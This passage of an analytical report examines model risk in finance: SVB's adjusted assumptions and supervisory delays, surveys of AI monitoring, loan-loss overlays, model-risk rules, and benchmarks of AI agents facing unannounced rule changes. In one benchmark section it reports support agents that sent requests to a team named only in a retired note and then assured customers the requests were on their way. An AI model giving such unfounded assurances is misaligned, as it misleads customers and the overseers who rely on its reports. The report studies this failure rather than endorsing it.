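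In April 2022, management lengthened the assumed duration of the deposits instead of selling long-dated bonds or buying more protection against rising rates. It cited a consultant's study and its own analysis. The change lowered measured risk without changing the bank's actual position. Rates kept rising and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, so EVE breached its limits again.

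In March 2022, managers also began removing the bank's hedges, contracts that protected its income if rates rose. They removed the last of these hedges in July, because they expected rates to fall and wanted to protect profits if that happened. Their income model predicted that SVB would earn more as rates rose, but in October they told supervisors that income would fall in the fourth quarter. The income model had failed silently. Managers had trusted it, and when the EVE model produced a warning, they changed the EVE model.

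Executives had little financial reason to act on the warning instead of changing the model. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that their bonuses depended mainly on return on equity and shareholder returns, with little or no link to risk management. The board's pay committee knew about the weaknesses but did not cut bonuses because it feared executives would leave.

### The failed liquidity tests

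From July 2022, federal rules required SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. SVB repeatedly failed that test, and by the end of August its 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion.

Management and supervisors both called this shortfall "operational", meaning SVB had not arranged enough ways to turn its securities into cash. The label made the problem sound less serious, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that SVB had apparently broken the rule and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors were well aware that SVB was breaking liquidity and risk-management standards but did not enforce them.

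Management tried to arrange more borrowing, but too slowly. In October it also changed the test's assumptions about customers' credit lines and payments within the day, which reduced the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Applied to August's figures, those changes would have cut the shortfall from $18 billion to $5 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in 2023.

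### What the supervisors saw

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco could issue formal findings that SVB had to address. They also had authority to lower its ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. For a bank of SVB's size, only Board staff could approve an enforcement action.

The table combines the 2023 review with the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

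| Date | Signal | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Annual examinations showed EVE breaches and a lack of back-testing | Informal advice and observations, but no formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| November 2021 | An examination found basic faults in the liquidity tests | Six formal findings, but a six-month delay in issuing new ratings |
| Late 2021 | An internal surveillance report noted an EVE breach | No clear effect on supervision of SVB |
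| January–April 2022 | SVB discussed the longer deposit assumption, then presented gaps in its risk management | No recorded concern |
| June 2022 | Surveillance staff listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses | A place on a watch list, but no full review of interest-rate risk |
| August 2022 | Examiners had found the board's oversight and risk management ineffective | The first downgrade since at least 2017, and plans for an enforcement agreement |
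| November 2022 | The income model had predicted a rise while income fell | A formal finding, with another downgrade planned for early 2023 |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital | A briefing for information only |

The enforcement agreement, which would have covered governance and liquidity, took more than seven months to draft, and SVB failed before supervisors could deliver it. It is therefore unknown whether the agreement could have changed the outcome.

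The OIG's first finding was that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth. Until 2021, examiners used a statistical model to plan how many hours to spend on each risk. In both 2019 and 2020, the recommended time was 50 hours for SVB's liquidity and thousands of hours for credit. A Board official told the OIG that the model's developers had tested it only on community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets. SVB had almost $70 billion in 2019, so supervisors were also relying on a model outside the conditions it was built for. Examiners spent more hours than recommended, but some felt bound by the model.

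A second finding was that the team for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which took over supervision of SVB in 2021, was not fully staffed until August 2022. The new team considered a downgrade in autumn 2021 but wanted more evidence, partly because the previous team had called SVB satisfactory only four months earlier.

The OIG also found that examiners should have examined interest-rate risk much more closely. They postponed a dedicated review until 2023 because they had found serious problems in governance and other areas. SVB's profits had reassured the earlier team despite the bank's weak risk management, while the new team concentrated on risk management and missed how quickly the bank's finances were deteriorating. The OIG called the complete removal of the hedges a significant error that should have been another warning sign. The Board accepted all seven of the OIG's recommendations,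 which included closer use of surveillance reports.

### The run of March 2023

During 2022, unrealised losses on the securities that SVB planned to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion. The bank's equity at the end of the year was $15.5 billion, and its accounts did not deduct those losses from it as long as the bank kept the securities.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise more than $2 billion of capital. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, many customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly, and unlike the examiners, they could act without anyone's agreement. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, a quarter of all deposits, and had requested another $100 billion for the next day. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

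SVB did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it later could not move its securities there fast enough. The Federal Reserve thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

### Why supervisors waited

The inquiries disagree about why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks and a change in supervisory policy from 2018. Staff told investigators they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

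In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. The review concluded that staff knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but that the looser rules had not caused the supervisory delays. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable* (Once, 2026) reports that examiners believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) adds that staff hesitated to act unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who could decide.

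Outsiders cannot check Starling's reasoning because the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part. A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website objects that Bowman had voted for the earlier deregulation. The two reviews nevertheless agree that staff wanted too much certainty before acting and that authority was unclear.

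Examination teams must now send supervision leaders a monthly report of any matters they were unsure whether to act on. This should help examiners raise concerns before they can prove them. But warnings about SVB had already reached senior officials, including the Board of Governors, so the new reports will help only if someone has to respond by a set date.

### When revising an assumption is right

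A bank can have good reason to change an assumption when it breaches a limit. Customers' behaviour changes, and a policy decision can make old assumptions wrong, as lenders found when pandemic relief ended. The limit itself may also be out of date. SVB's change had some support from a consultant's study.

The evidence for that change was weak. SVB had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low, so it had little data on how its newer depositors would behave when rates rose. Higher rates usually shorten the duration of deposits because customers gain more by moving their money, but SVB assumed a longer duration just as rates began to rise.

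A bank in this position can test the competing assumptions within months. Suppose deposits leave, or start to earn a market rate, at a steady pace. After six months, about 15% will have done so if deposits last three years on average, and about 22% if they last two. In the example above, those shares are $14 billion and $20 billion. The bank would have to follow a fixed group of accounts so that new deposits did not hide the departures. SVB did no back-testing of its interest-rate model.

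The bank could also report the result under both assumptions until the test was complete. The board in the example would then see a fall of 22% beside the new figure of 13%. It should also see that the breach disappears once the assumed duration passes about 2.8 years. A reviewer could then ask whether the data rule out a shorter duration. If they do not, the breach should stay open.

That reviewer needs the authority to refuse the change, and nobody at SVB reliably filled this role. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month SVB adopted the new assumption, and the post stayed empty until December. The financial risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. Internal audit had found faults in the interest-rate models but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

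The Federal Reserve could not establish why Silicon Valley Bank's management changed the liquidity assumptions in October 2022, but it could see that the changes made the test less demanding while the bank had a severe shortfall. A dated record of who proposed a change, how it affected any breach and what evidence would reverse it would be more useful than trying to work out motives later.

SVB should not have removed the hedges before testing the new assumption, even if the revision was well supported. Keeping them would have cost SVB some income if rates fell, but would have limited the damage if the assumption was wrong.

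Reviewers also need to examine assumptions that nobody has changed. When supervisors began to assess SVB's liquidity test in early 2023, October's revisions worried them less than a weakly supported assumption that many depositors would wait more than 30 days to withdraw their money. In the worst case they considered, correcting that assumption would have added $27 billion to projected withdrawals in the first 30 days. In March, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

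## Surveys and supervisory reviews of monitoring and human adjustment

Silicon Valley Bank's handling of its models is well documented because the bank failed. Evidence on how other firms monitor and correct their models comes mostly from surveys, in which firms report their own practices, and from supervisors' reviews of banks' adjustments to loan-loss forecasts. The surveys cover machine learning and other AI, while the loan-loss models are mostly conventional statistical ones.

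### The Bank of England's survey of August 2020

Five months into the pandemic, the Bank of England asked banks and insurers how it had affected their use of machine learning. It received 32 responses but excluded the six from insurers because they were too few to represent the industry. That left 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, whose assets made up about 88% of all UK bank assets.

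Nine of these 26 banks, or roughly 35%, reported worse model performance. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments). Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. Policy was part of this shock, because UK regulators had told lenders to offer payment holidays, but the survey does not separate the effect of policy from that of the virus.

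Banks could describe the effect only as small or large, so the survey cannot show how much accuracy the models lost or how much money that cost. It also does not show how banks noticed. A bank without a drift monitor might well have reported no problem, so worse monitoring could have made the result look better. The share of banks reporting a problem would have been 35% if models had deteriorated at half of the banks and 70% of those banks had noticed, or if models had deteriorated at every bank and about a third had noticed.

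The timing probably also hid some failures. In August 2020 many borrowers were still on payment holidays, and the government was still paying much of the wages of furloughed workers. A credit model could have become badly calibrated without unexpected defaults to reveal it.

After this experience, half of the banks surveyed said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. The Bank of England concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. Continuous monitoring is a sensible response to a sudden change, but the survey did not compare banks that used it with banks that did not.

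### Monitoring and automation since 2024

Later surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered more kinds of firms and asked about monitoring directly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents. Of those using AI, 88% measured accuracy or a similar metric, and 72% measured robustness and stability.

In the 2026 survey, 94% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only about half had ongoing monitoring. This does not mean that monitoring declined after 2024, because the earlier question was about which measures firms use to judge a model, and a firm can measure stability only before deployment. Ongoing monitoring may also not include a drift monitor, and neither survey figure shows how many firms have a fallback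 ready when an alarm goes off.

Firms rarely let AI decide alone. In 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In 2026, 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any sensitive activity, such as executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

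Human approval offers less protection than these figures suggest, because a person who approves each decision may not notice that the model has failed. In the 1,000-loan example, every application looks normal and has a plausible default probability, so someone who reviews them one at a time has no reason to object. The error is visible only in the totals, which someone accountable for the portfolio's losses has a reason to check. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop.

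All these figures depend on firms' own accounts. In October 2026 lawyers warned of an FCA crackdown on AI failings the regulator had detected at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

### Models from outside suppliers

Monitoring is harder when another company built the model. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey. They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important to their business, up from 35% in 2024.

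Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common difficulty in governing AI, reported by 54%, was applying model-risk management principles to suppliers' models.

A contract that requires a supplier to report outages does not cover silent failures. Suppose that 20 lenders use the same supplier's credit model and each expects 50 defaults a month. Chance typically moves each lender's total by about 14%, so a 20% rise at one lender could easily be noise. If the supplier collected results from all 20, it would expect 1,000 defaults a month with a typical chance variation of only 3%, so a 20% rise in the total would clearly not be noise. Lenders could get earlier warnings by requiring the supplier to pool and share outcomes. But because they share a model, a policy change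 could also make all 20 misprice loans at once.

UK regulators were due to begin directly overseeing the resilience of services from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. Wraight notes that financial firms remain responsible for their own risk management and contingency planning, so a lender still has to check whether a supplier's predictions are right.

### How banks forecast loan losses

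Overlays are the best-recorded form of human correction because banks publish their provisions, the money they set aside for bad loans, and often disclose how much of the total is based on judgement.

Before 2018, banks in the European Union generally waited for evidence of a loss before making a provision. After the financial crisis of 2008, critics blamed this approach for recognising losses too late. According to the ESRB (2023), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, the G20 group of large economies asked for the accounting standard that replaced it, IFRS 9. Banks must now forecast:

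expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

For a healthy loan (Stage 1), the bank provides for defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. If the borrower's risk has increased significantly since the loan began, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank provides for defaults over the loan's remaining life. Loans in default are in Stage 3.

Suppose a borrower owes £10,000 for four more years, has a 2% chance of default each year, and would leave half the debt unpaid after defaulting. Ignoring repayments and discounting, the Stage 1 provision is £100 and the Stage 2 provision is about £390. Deciding when risk has increased "significantly" therefore matters almost as much as estimating the risk. US banks follow a different standard, which counts lifetime losses from the start.

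The forecasts have to reflect the economic outlook, so a bank usually calculates losses under several scenarios and averages them, weighting each by its probability. If there is a 60% chance of a mild year with £5 million of losses and a 40% chance of a recession with £20 million, the provision is £11 million.

### Why the forecasts misread relief and inflation

Many loan-loss models predict defaults from a few economic series, such as unemployment. Suppose a bank has £1 billion of loans and loses half of what a borrower owes in each default. Its model predicts a default rate of 1% when unemployment is 4%, and half a percentage point more for each extra point of unemployment.

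| Period | Unemployment | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Overlay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 4% | 1% | 1% | £5m | £5m | None |
| Pandemic relief | 10% | 4% | 1% | £20m | £5m | −£15m |
| High inflation | 4% | 1% | 2% | £5m | £10m | +£5m |

During the relief period, people who lose their jobs can still pay because of government support, and payment holidays prevent some missed payments. This is policy-driven concept drift. Upstart's loans showed the same pattern in 2020, when US unemployment reached 14.8%.

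When prices later rise, most people keep their jobs, so the model predicts few defaults. It has no input for energy bills or higher mortgage payments. Policy causes only part of this second shock, when central banks raise interest rates.

No single correction works in both periods, because the model's errors have opposite signs. Retraining on the relief period would make the model give unemployment little weight, which could make its predictions badly wrong in the next recession without relief. A person who knows why the relationship changed can apply a temporary overlay without changing the model.

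### How banks adjusted the forecasts

The simplest overlay adds an amount to the total provision. At the end of 2020, for example, Lloyds Banking Group reported a central overlay of £400 million that it had not assigned to any particular group of loans. Banks had reason to add money even though defaults were low, because relief might only have postponed defaults.

Banks can make other adjustments within the forecast itself. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a paper from the consulting firm d-fine, lists several, including new economic scenarios, different scenario weights and higher default probabilities for certain industries. A bank can also move a whole group of loans to Stage 2 without waiting for individual borrowers to show signs of trouble.

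An adjustment inside the model is easier to check than an unassigned sum. If a bank doubles the default probability of steelmakers because energy prices have risen, it can later count how many steelmakers defaulted. A bank can use an unassigned sum to respond quickly to a risk nobody can locate yet, but the sum includes no prediction about any particular group.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, found in its second report on IFRS 9 that banks were still using overlays extensively after the pandemic, according to a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions. Risk.net's *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* reports that the EBA and the Bank of England both raised explicit concerns about overlays within a few weeks of each other in late 2023.

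### What supervisors found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked how they were providing for risks their older models were not built to capture. After public support had dealt with the pandemic's threat to borrowers, these risks included disrupted energy supplies, inflation and high interest rates.

In a May 2023 blog post, the ECB reported that a significant minority of banks did not capture some of the new risks at all, and that banks with an overlay did not always calculate it robustly. Some banks replied that their existing models covered these risks. The ECB rejected this because the banks had designed those models before 2018, and the models could not distinguish a shock's effects on different industries. A rise in energy prices hurts a steelmaker far more than a software company, but a model that uses only national output and unemployment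 treats them alike.

The supervisors repeated the exercise on the same banks a year later, using accounts for the end of 2023. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) says the repeat was partly meant to measure whether supervision had worked. According to Spain's central bank, Banco de España, the second review also examined how banks calculated their adjustments and who oversaw the process. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2024) reports that banks had made progress, but many still set aside too little or nothing for the new risks.

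These reviews give good evidence about banks' methods, because supervisors could question each bank and compare it with others. They do not show that the banks with overlays forecast their losses better. A bank that ignored energy prices may have had few customers exposed to them, and a bank with an elaborate overlay may have chosen the wrong amount.

### Comparing overlays with later losses

An overlay improves a forecast if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the model's error. In the inflation example, the model's forecast is £5 million too low, so any overlay between zero and £10 million helps. An overlay of £12 million would make the forecast £7 million too high, which is worse than leaving the model alone.

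Few studies apply such a test to overlays, and the nearest evidence concerns provisions as a whole. Behn (2023), in conference slides from the ECB, followed loans to companies from three quarters before default to two quarters after it. Banks using IFRS 9 set aside more before the default than banks under other accounting rules, but their provisions followed a similar path over time. Loans tended to move to Stage 2 late or not at all, and provisions still jumped when the borrower defaulted.

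This suggests that forward-looking accounting, including whatever judgement banks added, gave less early warning than its designers hoped. But the sample contains only loans that defaulted, so we cannot use it to measure how often banks raised provisions for borrowers who then repaid, which would be the equivalent of a drift monitor's false alarms. We also cannot tell from it whether the delay came from the models or from the people adjusting them.

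Judging a single overlay by its outcome can be unfair. Suppose a bank estimates a 25% chance that the end of relief will cause £20 million of extra losses. The right overlay is £5 million, but three times out of four the extra losses do not occur and the overlay looks like a mistake. Averaging over many overlays would help if the outcomes were independent, but 40 banks preparing for the same policy change in the same year provide little more evidence than one.

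Banks could make it much easier to compare adjusted and unadjusted forecasts by recording the model's original forecast, the overlay, the reason for it and the losses they expected in each group of loans. After several policy shocks, reviewers could see whether the adjusted forecasts were closer to actual losses than the original ones. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators recommend something similar when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, because comparing forecasts with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement.

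### Necessary correction or convenient adjustment

Overlays are most justified just after a policy change, when label delay leaves models without data on the new conditions. A credit officer can read an announcement that payment holidays will end and act the same day.

Critics can reply that banks often did not act the same day. By the ECB's first review, energy prices and interest rates had been rising for more than a year, and some banks still had no adjustment for them. Such delay removes the main advantage of human judgement over a model, which is that people can act before outcome data are available.

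The size of a manual adjustment can also be arbitrary. If two credit officers expect the same recession, one may add £5 million to the model's estimate and the other £15 million, and without a stated calculation nobody can tell which is better supported. Putting the judgement inside the model, for example by raising a scenario's weight from 20% to 40%, makes it explicit, but the new weight may still be wrong.

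Banks can also use overlays to smooth reported profits. Suppose a bank earns £120 million in one year and £80 million in the next. By adding a £20 million overlay in the first year and releasing it in the second, it can report £100 million in both. The same pattern could result if the bank sincerely expected losses that did not occur, so the accounts alone do not prove manipulation. A reviewer could better judge the release if the bank had written down in advance what would justify it, such as six months of normal repayments after relief ended.

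Supervisors and investors may also want different things from an overlay. IFRS 9 calls for an unbiased estimate of expected credit losses, while a supervisor whose job is to keep banks safe has reason to prefer a high one. The ECB mainly criticized banks for provisioning too little. If banks had responded by raising provisions without better evidence, they would have been safer, but their accounts would have been no more accurate.

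People adjusted the forecasts to account for what the models missed, and leaving the forecasts unadjusted in 2020 would have been hard to defend. The case that the adjustments were the right size is much weaker, because little published evidence tests it.

### What model-risk rules require

Regulators in four countries have issued or revised rules on models since 2023. The table covers their general model or AI rules. Rules for trading algorithms can be stricter. The EU, for example, requires a kill switch.

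| Country | Status | Monitoring and triggers | Fallback and human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Guidance revised in April 2026; not enforceable | Banks set their own performance thresholds and monitoring frequency | Overlays, adjustment or redevelopment if a model deteriorates |
| United Kingdom | Supervisory principles from 2023, for banks approved to use their own models for capital | Banks monitor performance against their own standards | Policies for underperforming models and independent review of overlays |
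| Canada | Guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Documented standards with breach thresholds and escalation procedures | Contingency plans |
| Singapore | Guidelines issued in October 2026; requirements start in 2027 and 2028 | Controls over the whole life of an AI system | Human oversight, according to the 2025 draft |

The US guidance replaced a 2011 framework and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. Regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which the guidance excludes, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

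Financial Institutions News reports that the UK principles apply to any technology, but that the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI and intended to build on them in 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at the Prudential Regulation Authority's meetings saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. Their view helps show what the rules cost, but firms are not neutral judges of whether they need more of them.

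Canada's rules are the most explicit about what should happen when a model fails. *Guideline E-23*, issued by OSFI, the country's main financial regulator, covers models used by banks, insurers and trust companies, including machine learning models. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) explains that a firm's monitoring standards should include thresholds for a breach, contingency plans and procedures for escalating problems. The guideline also mentions keeping a retired model as a benchmark or fallback, according to Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions*. Like any rollback, returning to a retired model helps more when the new model is faulty than when a policy has changed.

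In a letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI also told firms that use self-learning models, which keep updating themselves, to set their own criteria for what counts as a material change. Without such criteria, a credit model updating on relief-period data could gradually stop giving weight to missed payments, and nobody would have to approve the change.

Singapore's guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that oversight requirements start in October 2027 and controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028. Firms already have practical advice in a toolkit that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in March 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes.

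Letting firms choose their own thresholds makes sense because a daily trading model and a mortgage model need different ones, but it also lets a firm choose a threshold it will seldom breach. A lender could meet a monitoring requirement by checking its ranking score every month, and the failing model in the 1,000-loan example would have passed that check. To prepare for policy changes, the lender would also need a calibration check and an event-based trigger, such as a mandatory review when the government announces an end to relief.

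### Evidence that the rules work

A requirement to monitor models does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. The 2011 US guidance called for effective challenge and for comparing model outputs with actual outcomes. While it was in force, Silicon Valley Bank did no back-testing of its interest-rate model and changed an assumption, which made a warning disappear. This case shows that a large bank can almost entirely fail to comply with a written standard. It does not prove that the guidance was useless, since nobody can count any failures it prevented.

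The ECB's repeated review offers somewhat better evidence because it examined the same banks before and after supervisors intervened. More of them had adopted the recommended practices afterward, but the review had no comparison group, so some of that progress could have come from banks learning on their own. Adopting the practices also may not have made their loss forecasts more accurate.

Because the new rules start on different dates, researchers could run a stronger test by comparing how quickly Canadian lenders detect and correct failing models before and after May 2027, with US banks as a comparison group. Each lender would need to record when a policy changed, when the first alarm went off, who received it and when the lender changed its decisions. Regulators could start collecting those dates now to establish a baseline before the Canadian rules take effect.

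## AI agents in changed conditions

Regulators wrote most model-risk rules for systems that produce scores and forecasts. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, so it can do more damage between checks. Agents built on language models can read a new policy, look up a customer's account and issue a refund within minutes.

Most evidence about how AI agents handle change comes from tests in which researchers altered the rules or tools. Few of the tests involve finance, and hardly any involve a real decision by a government or central bank.

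### Changes that nobody announces

An agent's plan rests on assumptions that its instructions never mention, such as which folders it can write to. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took computer tasks that a model had already solved, identified an assumption behind the solution and made it false. They kept a change only if the old solution then failed and GPT-5.5 could still complete the task at least once. Seven models attempted each task five times, with these average success rates:

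| Set of tasks | Original conditions | After an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

These losses measure what happens when a change matters, not how often changes matter, because the researchers discarded the harmless ones.

Good results in normal conditions did not guarantee good results after a change. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4%. After the changes, GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2%, so a firm choosing between these two agents by their original scores would have picked the one that adapted worse.

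Many agents detected that something was wrong but kept following the old plan. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both detected the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. GPT-5.5 had some advantage, since the researchers used it to build the tasks and label the attempts.

When Singh and colleagues' instructions described the change but gave no advice on how to respond, the models recovered about 72% of the loss on average. Including altered versions of the same tasks in training also helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, which solved 29.5% of the changed tasks, compared with 11.1% after ordinary training.

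### Notes that go out of date

Agents that work for weeks or months save notes for later, and a rule change can make those notes wrong. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models sequences of 16 to 32 related tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, including railway ticketing and carbon credits. They changed rules, permissions, tools or resources 26 times without telling the agents. Rediscovering everything for each task would have used up much of an agent's limited resources.

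The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models. The last column is the share of necessary corrections the agent had saved after the first task affected by a change.

| Model | All tasks, no saved notes | All tasks, with notes | First task after a change, with notes | Corrections saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
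| GLM-5.3 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |

Some of the fall could come from differences between tasks, but Huang and colleagues also compared runs with and without notes on the same tasks. When resources became unavailable, the advantage from having notes shrank by 40 points between the last task before the change and the first task after it. It shrank by about 36 points when locations or tools changed. By the fourth affected task, agents had regained almost all of the advantage when locations changed, but were still almost nine points short when tools changed.

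The researchers examined 487 cases in which an agent had saved the old information correctly, to separate failure to update from failure to learn. Agents had recorded 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the notes that were still valid, so the main problem was slow correction, not forgetting. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since an agent cannot record a new rule before a task reveals it.

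Both experiments made their changes before a task began. *SWE-Shift* (2026) instead introduces a relevant but recoverable change while an agent is working, across 120 software scenarios. Some of these changes revise the agent's goal. A comparable financial test would suspend a tariff after an agent had begun selling shares in response to it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes hidden rules without notice and measures performance throughout the interaction, so it could show whether and how quickly an agent adapts.

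### Customer-support agents after a policy update

Refund and compensation policies are closer to a bank's daily work. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) simulated two companies, an airline with more than 10,000 internal documents and a supplier of AI services. An AI agent built a customer-support agent from each company's records, then had to update it through five rounds of policy changes without a list of the changes. All the support agents ran on the same language model, and the researchers automatically checked the final state of each customer's case.

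Some of the airline's support agents searched the original documents, while others used notes, graphs or instructions that the builder had distilled from them. Agents that searched the originals did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on cases under changed rules than on cases under entirely new rules. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents that used distilled material, because each update overwrote the old rule, whereas the original documents kept both the old and new versions.

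Agents with every rule they needed still failed about four in ten of the airline's cases. Their success rate also fell from about seven in ten to one in three once they held six or more outdated versions of the rules.

Agents also guessed when the policy didn't cover a case. The researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs, so the correct response was to leave that field alone or hand the case to a person. The support agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these cases. They sent each request to a team named only in a retired note, then assured the customer that the request was on its way.

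Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, and a different language model might do better. But the failure is serious for finance, where new rules often leave gaps until a regulator or compliance team fills them.

### A withdrawn rule in an identity-check agent

A similar failure happened in live use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked applicants' identities for a consumer credit product at an unnamed institution. The system settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days.

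The institution's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new policy, but the agents could not use it until a person approved it. In the meantime, the agents still required the check from applicants who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the mistake, which the agents' own monitoring had missed.

This was a silent failure caused by the institution's own policy rather than a government's. The agents followed an approved document correctly, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing. The delay came from the approval step, which was a safeguard against bad documents. Guda and colleagues propose treating an unapproved replacement as a warning that the current rule may be out of date, and sending the affected cases to people until someone approves the new version. They work for a consultancy and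 helped build the system, and outsiders cannot check their account.

### Why past data flatters a trading agent

Researchers usually test trading agents on historical prices. As in the experiment on Federal Reserve minutes, the agent's language model may have been trained on text about the outcome. Suppose an agent predicts 100 market moves. Its model has memorized 20 of them, and it guesses the other 80, getting half of those right. It scores 60%, which looks like skill, but it would score 50% on new data. Policy shocks make the problem worse because people write most about the largest market moves.

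*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes earlier research which found that telling a model to ignore what it remembers does not work. This benchmark instead hides the names of Chinese shares, the dates, or both, and has ten "attackers" try to recover them. Hiding these details works better for prices than for policy news, because an article about a tariff announcement usually reveals its date.

Testing a model only on data from after its training avoids the problem more directly. *StockBench* (2025) tested agents on the US market from March to July 2025 and found that success on questions about finance did not necessarily carry over to trading. That period includes the April tariff shock, but its five months of daily prices provide little more than one independent case for judging how agents handle policy shocks.

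Such a test also goes out of date, because each new model is trained on more recent history. The usable period shrinks, and researchers cannot compare old and new models on the same months. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) argues for testing agents on live data instead. Models cannot have memorized live data, but researchers have to wait for the next policy shock.

A rising market can make an agent look skilled even if it remembers nothing. Suppose an agent's portfolio moves 1.5 times as much as the market. It gains 15% when the market rises by 10% and loses 15% when the market falls by 10%, and neither result reflects skill. *From Knowing to Doing* therefore separates each return into the part explained by the whole market, the part explained by common investing styles, and a remainder specific to the chosen shares. Only the remainder is evidence of skill at choosing shares. A test that covers both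 a rise and a fall shows the difference between market exposure and skill.

A trading agent's design may affect its behaviour more than its language model does. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran four agent designs in live share and cryptocurrency markets. Their behaviour ranged from aggressive to conservative, and changing the model made less difference. A bank that retests its agent only when a supplier releases a new model could therefore miss the effect of its own changes to the agent's instructions or memory.

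### Payment decisions when the odds are known

Large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment immediately, and a bank must decide how much money to keep available and which payments to delay. In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), central-bank economists Aldasoro and Desai gave OpenAI's o3 model three such decisions, ten times each.

| Situation | Usual decision | Runs with that decision |
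|---|---|---|
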